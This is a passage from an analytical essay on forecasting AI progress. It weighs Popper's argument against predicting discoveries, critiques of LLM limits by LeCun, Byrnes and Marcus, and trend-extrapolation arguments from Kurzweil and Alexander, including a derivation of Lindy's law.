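The wheel is an unusual example because describing it is most of the work of inventing it. Many other problems can be stated long before anyone can solve them. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the claim, but the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 used mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's time. A mathematician in 1900 could not have described this proof without finding it, but could have predicted that somebody would settle the question and said exactly what would count as settling it.

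Human-level Go was also a problem of this kind. For decades, researchers could say precisely that they wanted a program that beats a top professional in an even match, without knowing how AlphaGo would do it. Such problems resemble the puzzles in Kuhn's account of normal science, because researchers can describe a solution using existing concepts even if they need new ones to produce it.

A clearly stated problem may have no solution. Inventors have wanted a perpetual motion machine for centuries, but the laws of physics rule it out. The ancient Greeks tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Predicting a solution therefore requires some reason to think one exists. The existence of human Go players was a good reason to think a machine could play at their level, because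 human brains are physical systems.

Given such a reason, a forecaster can be fairly confident of success without knowing which approach will work. Suppose that researchers are trying ten independent approaches to a problem and that each has a 15% chance of succeeding within twenty years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

A forecaster considering ten independent approaches can be 85% sure that any particular one will fail and still be 80% sure that at least one will succeed. An approach that nobody has thought of yet can only raise the probability of a solution. But if all ten approaches depend on overcoming the same obstacle, they may fail together, and the true probability could be far below 80%.

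Dates are harder to predict. After Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, thought it might take ten years. AlphaGo won two years later. Both men had stated the goal correctly, and Coulom knew the existing techniques as well as anyone, but his estimate was still five times too long.

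Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a serious gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was close to giving up on repairing it when he suddenly saw how. Nobody knew more about the problem, yet he could not tell that he was about to solve it. Even an expert may therefore have very little idea how much work remains on a problem.

A forecaster can instead look at how often people solve similar problems. If people solve a fraction *q* of comparable open problems each year, the chance that they solve a given one within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ. At a hypothetical rate of 2% a year, that gives 18% within ten years and 64% within fifty. Lindy's law is another way to estimate when a discovery will happen. Neither method uses information about the solution, so Popper's argument doesn't directly apply to either.

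But new knowledge can change the rate. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. It was proposed in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. A rate estimated from the years before mathematicians had computers would not allow for any acceleration from computers. A weaker form of Popper's difficulty therefore remains, because forecasters who do not need to know the next discovery must still assume that no discovery will greatly change the rate of discovery.

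Popper's argument is strongest when few people have even described the goal. Before GPT-3, for example, hardly anyone had proposed building a text predictor that could learn a new task from two or three examples in its prompt.

### Masrani and Daniel on laws and trends

Masrani used Popper to attack longtermism, the view that improving humanity's long-term future should be a leading moral priority. Longtermists often rely on forecasts about very capable AI, and Masrani considered such forecasts impossible. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in an online discussion that some long-range predictions clearly work, citing astronomy and climate science.

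Daniel's main example was climate change. How much harm warming does by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture and government policy, all of which depend on knowledge that people do not have yet. Nobody concludes that planning for climate change is pointless. Daniel granted that forecasting AI may be harder, but he thought the difference was one of degree. A forecaster could still make conditional statements, such as what it would cost to buy as much computing power as a human brain has if Moore's law continued. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

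Masrani answered that the two kinds of forecast differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts rest on trends. Laws of physics hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Trends stop, so a child who grows one foot in its first year and two feet in its second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. He accepted some extrapolation but objected to extending trends arbitrarily far. He gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

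The distinction between laws and trends is sound, but it does not separate climate from AI as neatly as Masrani suggests. Forecasters can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit in 2070, which depends on economic growth, politics and inventions. Climate scientists therefore calculate the warming under several emission scenarios, which gives them conditional predictions of the sort Popper allowed. Daniel is right that people can plan sensibly with such forecasts.

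His own example is weaker than his reply, however. Computing power is only an input, so to predict what AI systems will do from its price, a forecaster needs an account of how capability depends on computing power, and that relationship could change with the next technique. Climate science has a well-tested theory connecting emissions to temperature, whereas AI had at best measured regularities when the two men were writing. Masrani was therefore right that AI forecasts had much less support.

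Including a date does not make the fifty-year AGI forecast nonsensical. The forecast may be badly supported, depending on the reasons behind it, and it is vague unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI. But a forecast that AI will pass some specified test by 2070 is meaningful, and evidence can reasonably lead a person to find it more or less likely. Popper's complaint against historicists was narrower and more useful here. He thought that a historicist, attached to a favourite trend, "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change." A forecaster can meet that complaint by saying what keeps a trend going and what would end it.

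Forecasts can also change the conditions they depend on. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of the weaknesses of capitalism and take steps to prevent the revolution he predicted. Chip companies, by contrast, helped Moore's law hold for many years by planning their research to meet the doubling it predicted. An AI forecast may likewise help to make itself true by attracting investment, or false by frightening a government into restricting research.

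### How far the argument reaches

Popper's argument applies mainly to one of the three questions about the next revolution, namely *which* development it will be. If the revolution depends on a radically new concept, no list of candidates written today can contain it. If it combines familiar ideas, somebody may already have described it, and the forecaster has the practical problem of picking it out from thousands of others. The argument also makes forecasts of effect less certain, because a technique's effect on society will depend on later knowledge and choices, as Deutsch's nuclear example shows.

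Nobody can count the steps to a discovery that depends on an unknown idea, so a precise date for it deserves very little confidence. Rates and trends can still support a broad range of dates, as long as the forecaster remembers that new knowledge may change those rates and trends.

The argument gives almost no reason to doubt that another revolution will come. If anything, Popper's first two steps make one easier to believe in, because they describe a world in which knowledge keeps growing in unexpected and important ways. They also count against confident denials. Someone who insists that researchers will find no way past a particular limitation of LLMs before 2035 is predicting what people will fail to discover, and can't see the next nine years of discoveries any better than an optimist can. To support that prediction, they would need to argue that the obstacle lies in the technique itself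 and that no addition to it will help.

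## The view that present failures show where a technique will stop

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures at which it takes in heat (*T*h) and gives it off (*T*c). In modern terms, the greatest share of the heat it can turn into work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A steam engine running between 450 and 300 kelvins cannot turn more than a third of its heat into work, however good its valves and pistons. Someone who knows this limit can tell where improvement in the efficiency of such engines must stop without knowing what their builders will invent.

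Critics of current AI hope to find its limits by studying how it works. They have good reason to try, because early data on an S-curve give almost no information about its ceiling, and understanding the technique may be the only way to estimate it. This kind of reasoning has worked in AI before. People had to write every rule of an expert system by hand, so anyone who noticed how much unwritten knowledge ordinary judgement requires had reason to expect the technique to stall.

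Some critics prove a theorem about a class of systems, some argue from how a technique works, and others argue from observed failures. A true theorem may cover fewer systems than its readers think. An argument from how a technique works may depend on an assumption that real systems do not meet. An observed failure may have several causes, only some of which last.

### Perceptrons and the XOR problem

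The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is above zero, and 0 otherwise. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights have severe limits. The best-known example is that a single unit cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

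Suppose that some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and some constant *b* did make a single unit compute XOR. They would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each pair of inputs:

- for inputs 0 and 0, output 0: *b* ≤ 0
- for inputs 1 and 0, output 1: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1, output 1: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- for inputs 1 and 1, output 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and the last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. They cannot both be true, so no such weights exist, and no amount of training will find them.

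A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 > 0, which happens when at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 > 0, which happens only when both are. A third unit subtracts the second unit's output and 0.5 from the first unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero. For inputs 1 and 0, the result is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network outputs 1. For inputs 1 and 1 it is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and for inputs 0 and 0 it is 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the network outputs 0 in both cases.

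Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this. Researchers lacked a good way to train them, because Rosenblatt's method did not work out how much a unit in an earlier layer had contributed to an error. Minsky and Papert also judged that extending perceptrons to many layers would prove "sterile", but they called this judgement intuitive and said that others should test it. Many readers nevertheless gave it the same authority as the book's theorem about single-layer perceptrons.

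The guess suited a rival group of researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two schools of early AI, one that used logic and one that used statistics. The logical school, which included Minsky and Papert, was already getting much of the funding by 1969, so the book was probably not the only reason work on neural networks declined. Backpropagation later supplied the missing training method. The theorem is still true of single-layer perceptrons, but hardly anyone now wants to use them for hard problems.

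Theorems about LLMs need equally careful reading. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on how reliably any model can produce acceptable output, which for code might mean output that fails no more than a set number of tests. One of its results covers models whose random choices carry no information about the right answer beyond what the input contains. But an agent that runs its code and reads the error messages receives new information on every attempt, so a ceiling calculated from the original request alone may not apply to it.

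### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus began attacking symbolic AI in 1965. He argued that skilled people mostly respond to a situation as a whole, using their bodies and a lifetime of familiarity with the world, rather than following rules. He concluded that a program made of rules would keep running into cases its programmers had not thought to describe. Dreyfus reasoned from how skill and rule-based programs work, and his argument described the later troubles of expert systems quite well.

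Dreyfus also criticised how optimists reasoned. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had identified what he called the first-step fallacy, treating an early success as the first step on a path that is bound to reach its end. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and assuming that anyone who keeps climbing will reach the sky. An early success does not rule out a serious problem ahead that nobody has noticed.

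Pointing out the fallacy removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the path ends. To predict a stopping point, Dreyfus needed a separate argument, and some of his were much better than others. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. If Papert reported it fairly, this was a guess about hardware. Robots now play table tennis against amateurs. Papert published his own guess about many-layered networks the following year.

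In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course about LLMs, Bergstrom and West apply Bar-Hillel's idea to current forecasts. They mock the reasoning that LLMs cannot do mathematics yet but will only get better. LLMs did get better at mathematics, but the reasoning was still weak because past improvement alone did not guarantee more.

Bergstrom and West then list limits that they expect LLMs to meet, each with its own mechanism. One is model collapse, which happens when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. In the example they reproduce, a program that draws handwritten digits is trained on its own drawings, and after 30 rounds the digits are blurred and nearly identical. They compare this to photocopying a photocopy. The comparison works if nobody checks the copies, but when reasoning models learn from their own output, a program checks it first.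 Model collapse is therefore a greater threat in subjects where output is hard to check.

### LeCun on compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs starts from the fact that they are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

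*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never correct. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. His slides for a later talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), repeat the formula and the conclusion but add that the formula assumes independent errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun had already admitted in a 2024 interview that this was a strong assumption.

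Even if the assumption held, the formula would not give a fixed limit. Success falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/*e*, where *e* is the error rate per token. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates this length as about 70 tokens when *e* is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. Each time training halves the error rate, the model can write answers twice as long with the same reliability. To show that LLMs have a fixed limit, LeCun would need to show that training cannot push *e* below some minimum, and the formula doesn't include one.

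Miranda identifies three assumptions: *e* is the same for every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. The last probably matters most. Suppose a model goes off track with probability *e* at each step, but once off track it gets back with probability *r* at each step, perhaps because a test fails and it revises its code. Over a long job it will be on track for a share *r*/(*e* + *r*) of the steps. With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is 91%, no matter how long the job is. Miranda proposes to test whether real models paired with a proof checker behave more like this or more like LeCun's formula, but gives no results.

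LeCun could answer that he counts a token as an error only if no correct answer can follow it, so recovery is impossible by definition. The algebra then holds, but the meaning of *e* has changed. If a correct answer may include a wrong step that the model later corrects, very few tokens rule out a correct answer, and *e* is far lower than the rate at which a reader notices mistakes. An agent that runs experiments all night, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, would be useless if each token had a 1% chance of ruining the whole job.

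The argument fits the models of 2023 better than it fits reasoning models. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains that LLMs could not change text they had already produced, so an early error became part of the input for everything after it. In one of its prompts, a pen and a pencil together cost $2.50, the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, and the model is told to give the pen's price before explaining it. A model that complies has to produce the answer (25 cents) before any written working. Reasoning models do the working first and can drop a bad line of thought before they reply, although they are still autoregressive.

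Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context, and they give these *k* key tokens a separate error rate:

*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If *k* grows more slowly than the length of the text, success falls much more slowly than LeCun predicted. But that slower growth is a hypothesis. If key tokens made up 9% of the text at any length, the decline would still be exponential, with a longer half-life. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together. Their better evidence is that several attempts at the same problem tend to go wrong in different places. In one experiment they cite, taking the most common of several answers raised a model's score on a set of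 school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. This method doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt fails in the same way.

Errors that depend on one another can also make failure more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error raises the chance of another. The probability of failure at step *t* is then roughly *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the initial rate and *c* is the strength of the effect. If *c* were 0.02, failure would be about seven times as likely at step 100 as at step 1. The paper does not estimate *c* from data, so it shows only that dependence between errors does not necessarily help LLMs. Researchers have to measure whether it helps or hurts for each system and kind of task.

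### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun's wider case does not depend on the formula. He thinks that text omits most of what animals learn by seeing and acting, and he points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In his 2024 slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things LLMs are not good for. Much of that list is out of date as a description of LLMs in general. His complaint about physical skill is more durable, because it concerns the kind of data that LLMs learn from.

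He has also compared amounts of data, but the difference he calculated mostly disappeared in under two years. In January 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old child had seen 50 times as much data as an LLM. By September 2025 his figure for the child was only about 20% higher than the LLM's, partly because training sets had grown and partly because he had cut his estimate of what each optic nerve fibre carries from ten bytes per second to one.

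LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action, so that a machine can compare actions before choosing one. He would train it on video and other sensory data, and have it predict an abstract summary of what comes next, because predicting every detail is impossible. Brown University (2026) reports that he was still making this argument in April 2026. His argument both criticizes LLMs and forecasts which development will come next, and the criticism could be right even if a design other than his succeeds where LLMs fail.

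### Imitation and continual learning

Continual learning means learning lasting lessons from experience after deployment. Employees do this for years, but developers normally fix an LLM's weights before release, so afterwards it can only keep notes in its prompt or in files. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate learners will not give it their ability to learn.

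Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. A transformer is trained on the whole process to predict the program's moves. Someone then fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play. To keep improving as the original would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes as it runs. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out what a large learning procedure will arrive at after millions of steps is to carry out the steps, which means running the procedure itself rather than imitating it.

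Byrnes illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment. Developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from an LLM's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the LLM will be unable to build on what the books contain. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and an LLM has only a fixed number of layers to work through this chain each time it produces a token. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so sentences that meant nothing at first come to make sense, but the LLM's weights stay the same from the first token to the last.

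The main reply in the discussion under the essay is that the limit on layers applies to each token separately. A model can write down a conclusion and read it back, so later computation can start where earlier computation finished. A model might explain matrices to itself in terms it already handles well, and reinforcement learning could reward explanations that prove useful later. Byrnes answers that such notes only add to the textbook, which the model still has to interpret with the same weights. The two sides disagree about whether good enough notes can substitute for changing the weights.

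The evidence does not settle this. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. One commenter cited research in which transformers trained to imitate programs that learn by trial and error seemed to pick up the ability to learn. Byrnes objected that a transformer may simply have copied the program's final strategy. He proposed ending the training data well before the program stops improving, then checking whether the transformer overtakes it. The commenter then conceded that the graph he had relied on did not show this. The test would cost little compared with training an LLM, and forecasters would learn more from a clear result than from further argument.

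Byrnes expects somebody to invent real continual learning sooner or later, probably as a procedure that changes weights. He does not claim that LLMs are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. Another commenter pointed to work by the company Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to an LLM's weights. Byrnes does not count that as real continual learning, because he reserves the term for systems that can build new concepts on top of one another indefinitely. His argument is therefore strongest against the forecast that longer prompts and better notes will be enough.

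### Marcus and the missing ingredient

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reasons mainly from what LLMs get wrong. In 2022 he and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about whether larger versions of GPT-3 would overcome its failures. Alexander said Marcus claimed the failures proved that statistical AI was a dead end. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never claimed proof. He argued that companies had spent one of the biggest budgets in the history of science testing the idea of simply making models larger, so the remaining failures were evidence that researchers should try something else.

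A failure can suggest that a technique lacks something without identifying what it lacks. Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. They disagreed more about what was missing. Marcus put the chance that it would have to include symbol manipulation, the handling of explicit rules and facts, at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. Marcus also noted that he and LeCun agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough, but LeCun's proposed ingredient is the world model.

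How much a failure counts as evidence of a missing ingredient depends on how likely it would be if nothing were missing. Suppose someone considers two explanations equally likely: the technique lacks an ingredient, or the model is merely too small. A small model fails at most hard tasks in either case. If the failure has a probability of 95% under the first explanation and 70% under the second, observing it raises the probability of a missing ingredient only from 50% to 58%. If the failure persists as developers make the model a hundred times larger, and this has a probability of 90% under the first explanation but 20% under the second, the probability of a missing ingredient rises from 50% to 82%. These invented figures show why a long list of mistakes by one model is weaker evidence than a single kind of mistake that persists as models get larger.

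Marcus had some evidence of the better kind. He cited BIG-bench, a large set of tests by 442 authors. The BIG-bench paper had just reported that models improved with size on many tasks but not all, and it concluded that some problems would need new approaches. Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives.

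Nobody has built such a model. Developers added reinforcement learning, long step-by-step reasoning and tools, so the leading systems of 2026 are not enlarged copies of GPT-3 and cannot settle the bet. Marcus had said in advance that he would count it as a paradigm shift if LLMs became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. Today's agents come fairly close to that description, and researchers have paired LLMs with Lean, a symbolic system that checks the LLMs' proofs. Alexander could reply that the most important component is still a descendant of GPT-3. Marcus foresaw this too, and said that both camps could claim victory if the first AGI were half LLM and half symbolic.

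### When a failure shows a lasting limit

A failure is good evidence of a lasting limit only if the argument specifies which systems it covers and developers have reason to keep building systems of that kind. Developers could easily abandon single-layer perceptrons once they were able to train a second layer. A limit that applies to a much wider class of systems is harder to avoid. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and no future technique will change that. But the result rules out very little that people want from AI, because a useful tool only has to analyse the programs that people actually write. The more techniques a theorem covers, the fewer useful capabilities it tends to rule out.

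The assumptions also have to hold for the system people use, including its tools. In the GLM-5.1 study, better software alone turned some failures into successes, and a critic who tested only the original setup might have blamed the LLM for those failures. Before calling a failure a limit of the technique, a researcher should therefore vary the size of the model, the instructions and the software, and let the system check its own work where possible.

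The task must also be impossible without the missing ability. Byrnes himself suggests that a person who had read two billion lines of code could finish an eight-hour programming job without learning anything new. An LLM that cannot learn on the job might therefore still do much of the work that requires people to learn. One of his critics similarly argues that existing concepts may be enough for a lot of further progress in AI research. If so, the lack of continual learning could last for years and still be a poor guide to when AI will transform that work.

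Adding a date makes the claim much stronger. "An LLM with fixed weights cannot master an entirely new field from its prompt" is a statement about a mechanism, and the linear algebra experiment could test it this year. "AI will not learn on the job before 2035" also assumes that nobody will find a practical way to update the weights by then. A forecaster can accept the first statement, reject the second, and watch for such a method.

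## The view that trends outlast the techniques behind them

Each technique may follow its own S-curve, but overall AI capabilities keep rising if a new technique starts to climb as the old one flattens. LeCun and Marcus could therefore be right that LLMs will stall, and someone who extended the trend in AI capabilities could still be roughly right about the 2030s.

A trend can outlast its techniques only if their replacements are good enough and arrive on time. Suppose each technique has a ceiling *R* times as high as the one before, and a replacement comes every *D* years. Growth then averages a factor of *R*^(1/*D*) a year. If each ceiling is ten times as high as the last and replacements come every ten years, that is 26% a year. If they come every twenty years, it is 12%, and if they stop coming, growth stops at the last technique's ceiling. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore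 assuming that replacements will keep coming at about the same pace and keep raising the ceiling by about the same factor.

### Moore's law and five computing technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that earlier generations expected the future to be much like their present, and that people today expect progress but underestimate how much it is speeding up. His main example of a trend that outlasts its techniques is computing. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he described plotting 49 famous computing devices from the previous century on a graph. He found that computing power had grown exponentially through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law covers.

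*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) includes 38 years of transistor prices under Moore's law. Prices fell by an average of about 39% a year, making a transistor roughly a hundred million times cheaper over the whole period.

Kurzweil's explanation was that researchers come under pressure to find a new technology when the current one nears its limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't shrink them any further, then turned to the transistor, which already had a small market in radios. He accepted that people might not be able to tell which technology would come next, so Popper's argument mostly doesn't apply to his forecast. But he did guess that chips would become three-dimensional. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but much of the later improvement came from smaller transistors and chips that do many calculations in parallel.

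The graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because it contains only four changes of technology and Kurzweil chose the devices and the measure after he knew the outcome. With a different measure, the trend can break. The clock speed of processors, meaning the number of steps they take each second, rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then almost stopped because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept growing. A forecaster in 2000 who extrapolated the number of transistors would have done well for 2015, but extrapolating clock speed would have given a badly wrong answer.

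### The airspeed record

The speed record for aircraft followed Kurzweil's pattern for seventy years and then stopped. Propeller planes raised it from 41 km/h in 1906 to 275 km/h in 1920 and 656 km/h in 1931, but only to 755 km/h by 1939. They were approaching a physical limit, because a propeller loses efficiency as its blade tips near the speed of sound. In 2017 a heavily modified wartime fighter reached 855 km/h, only 13% faster after 78 more years of work on piston engines.

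Jets then took over and raised the speed record from 976 km/h, set by a Gloster Meteor in November 1945, to 3,331 km/h, set by a Lockheed YF-12A in 1965. The closely related SR-71 Blackbird reached 3,530 km/h in July 1976, only 6% faster, and that record still stands fifty years later.

Engineers knew how to go faster. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither counts towards the jet record, and no government or company wanted a faster crewed jet enough to pay for one. A trend can therefore end because nobody will fund the next technique, even if it is physically possible.

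Demand for capable AI is far greater than demand for aircraft faster than the SR-71 ever was. But that demand depends on results. When expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, funding disappeared, and more than twenty years passed before the deep learning wave. If LLMs stopped improving, investors might leave just when researchers needed money to develop a replacement.

### Alexander's two essays

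In May 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had argued with Marcus about GPT-3, published two essays defending extrapolation on his site, Astral Codex Ten. The first, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, responds to people who dismiss AI trends by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Alexander agrees, but points out that the slowdown need not come at the time someone is analysing the trend. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to do the same. He also mentions a Wharton team that predicted an early slowdown in AI.

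In all three cases, forecasters called the end of a trend too soon. Alexander picked them to make that point, so they do not show how often such calls are wrong. He also discusses the airspeed record, and thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted where it would stop. In his view, the best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand what produces it, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how quickly a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For people who do not trust anyone's model of AI, he recommends Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years earlier, so he expects the trend to last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

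The second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, answers people who think that AGI requires a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. Alexander asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. LeCun thinks AGI could come from deep learning without LLMs, which would require an advance as large as the transformer. Someone with deeper doubts might think it requires an advance as large as deep learning itself. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so by Lindy's law he expects advances of those sizes in about nine and sixteen years. He also gives the first a 25% chance of arriving within about three years and the second a 25% chance of arriving within about five.

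### Deriving the numbers

Alexander explains Lindy's law with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the hour before the next eruption would be a remarkable coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely.

To turn this into a formula, suppose that someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life. Let *f* be the fraction of its life that has already passed, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the process has lasted *t* years, its full life is *t*/*f*. It will end within *s* more years if *t*/*f* is less than *t* + *s*, which means that *f* is greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of that is

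*P*(ends within *s* more years) = 1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*).

For a process that has lasted seven years, this gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within the next two. The chance reaches one quarter when *s* = *t*/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. It reaches one half when *s* = *t*, so the process is as likely as not to last as long again.

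The same formula follows from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a process lasts longer than *x* years is (*x*₀/*x*)^α, where *x*₀ is the shortest possible lifetime. Once it has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts another *s* is (*t*/(*t* + *s*))^α. Alexander's figures require α to be 1. He states the law as how long a process will last "on average", but when α is 1 the average remaining lifetime is infinite, because a few processes last extraordinarily long, and only the median equals the time so far. For the average to equal it, α must be 2, which raises the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years from 22% to 40%. The everyday wording of Lindy's law is too vague to determine which figure to use.

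### When the trend began

The result also depends heavily on the starting date, and AI offers several plausible ones.

| Start of the trend | Years by 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, the ImageNet result | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, the first reasoning model | 2 | 50% |

Alexander admits that starting the count in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. His rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, the count should start in 2024, and the chance of another change by 2028 is about one half. If reasoning models continued an older trend, 2019 or an earlier date is more reasonable. Choosing the start date therefore requires looking at the measurements, even though Alexander offers the rule for conditions of "true ignorance".

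The present trend could also end because progress speeds up, which might happen if AI systems began to do much of the research themselves. The 22% covers both a speedup and a slowdown, so the chance of a slowdown within two years should be lower. Lindy's law doesn't show how to divide the 22% between the two.

### Whether trends and inventions follow Lindy's law

*The Lindy Effect* (Cook, 2012) compares three kinds of survival by their hazard rate, the chance that something will end in the next short interval, given that it has lasted until now. A person's hazard rate rises with age, so an old person can expect fewer remaining years than a young one. A radioactive atom's hazard rate is constant, so its age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. For technologies, Cook uses a hazard rate of *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant and *t* is the technology's age. This rate falls with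 age, which produces Lindy's law.

It would be surprising if AI trends simply grew sturdier with age, but Lindy's law does not require this. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it arises even when the hazard rate is constant, as long as nobody knows how high the rate is. Each year of survival is evidence that it is low. Dorsch, in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out a model of this kind, in which two numbers, α and β, describe what the forecaster believed about the hazard rate beforehand. In that model,

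*P*(lasts *s* more years) = ((β + *t*)/(β + *t* + *s*))^α.

When α is 1 and β is 0, this is the formula behind Alexander's figures. A larger β works like extra years of earlier evidence. If someone already had the equivalent of ten years of evidence that such advances are rare before considering the transformer, β would be 10. With α still at 1, the chance of another advance within three years would then be 3/22, or about 14%, instead of 25%.

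Some prior belief of this sort is clearly necessary. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the simple formula would have given a 50% chance of another advance as large within one more year. On the day after the paper appeared, it would have given a 50% chance of one by the following day, which nobody should believe. The derivation assumes that the forecast is made at a random moment in the wait, but people pay most attention to an invention just after it appears.

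Alexander's reasoning about research suggests a different distribution from Lindy's law. He considers the objection that later discoveries are harder to make, and replies that fields also gain researchers, so the time between advances usually stays about the same. But if advances come at a constant, known rate, the time since the last one doesn't affect when the next will come, as with Cook's atoms. At one advance every nine years, the chance of one within three years is 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. Counting only three advances of that size in the seventy years since the 1950s lowers the chance to 12%. The estimate depends more on which inventions are counted than on the choice between a constant rate and Lindy's law.

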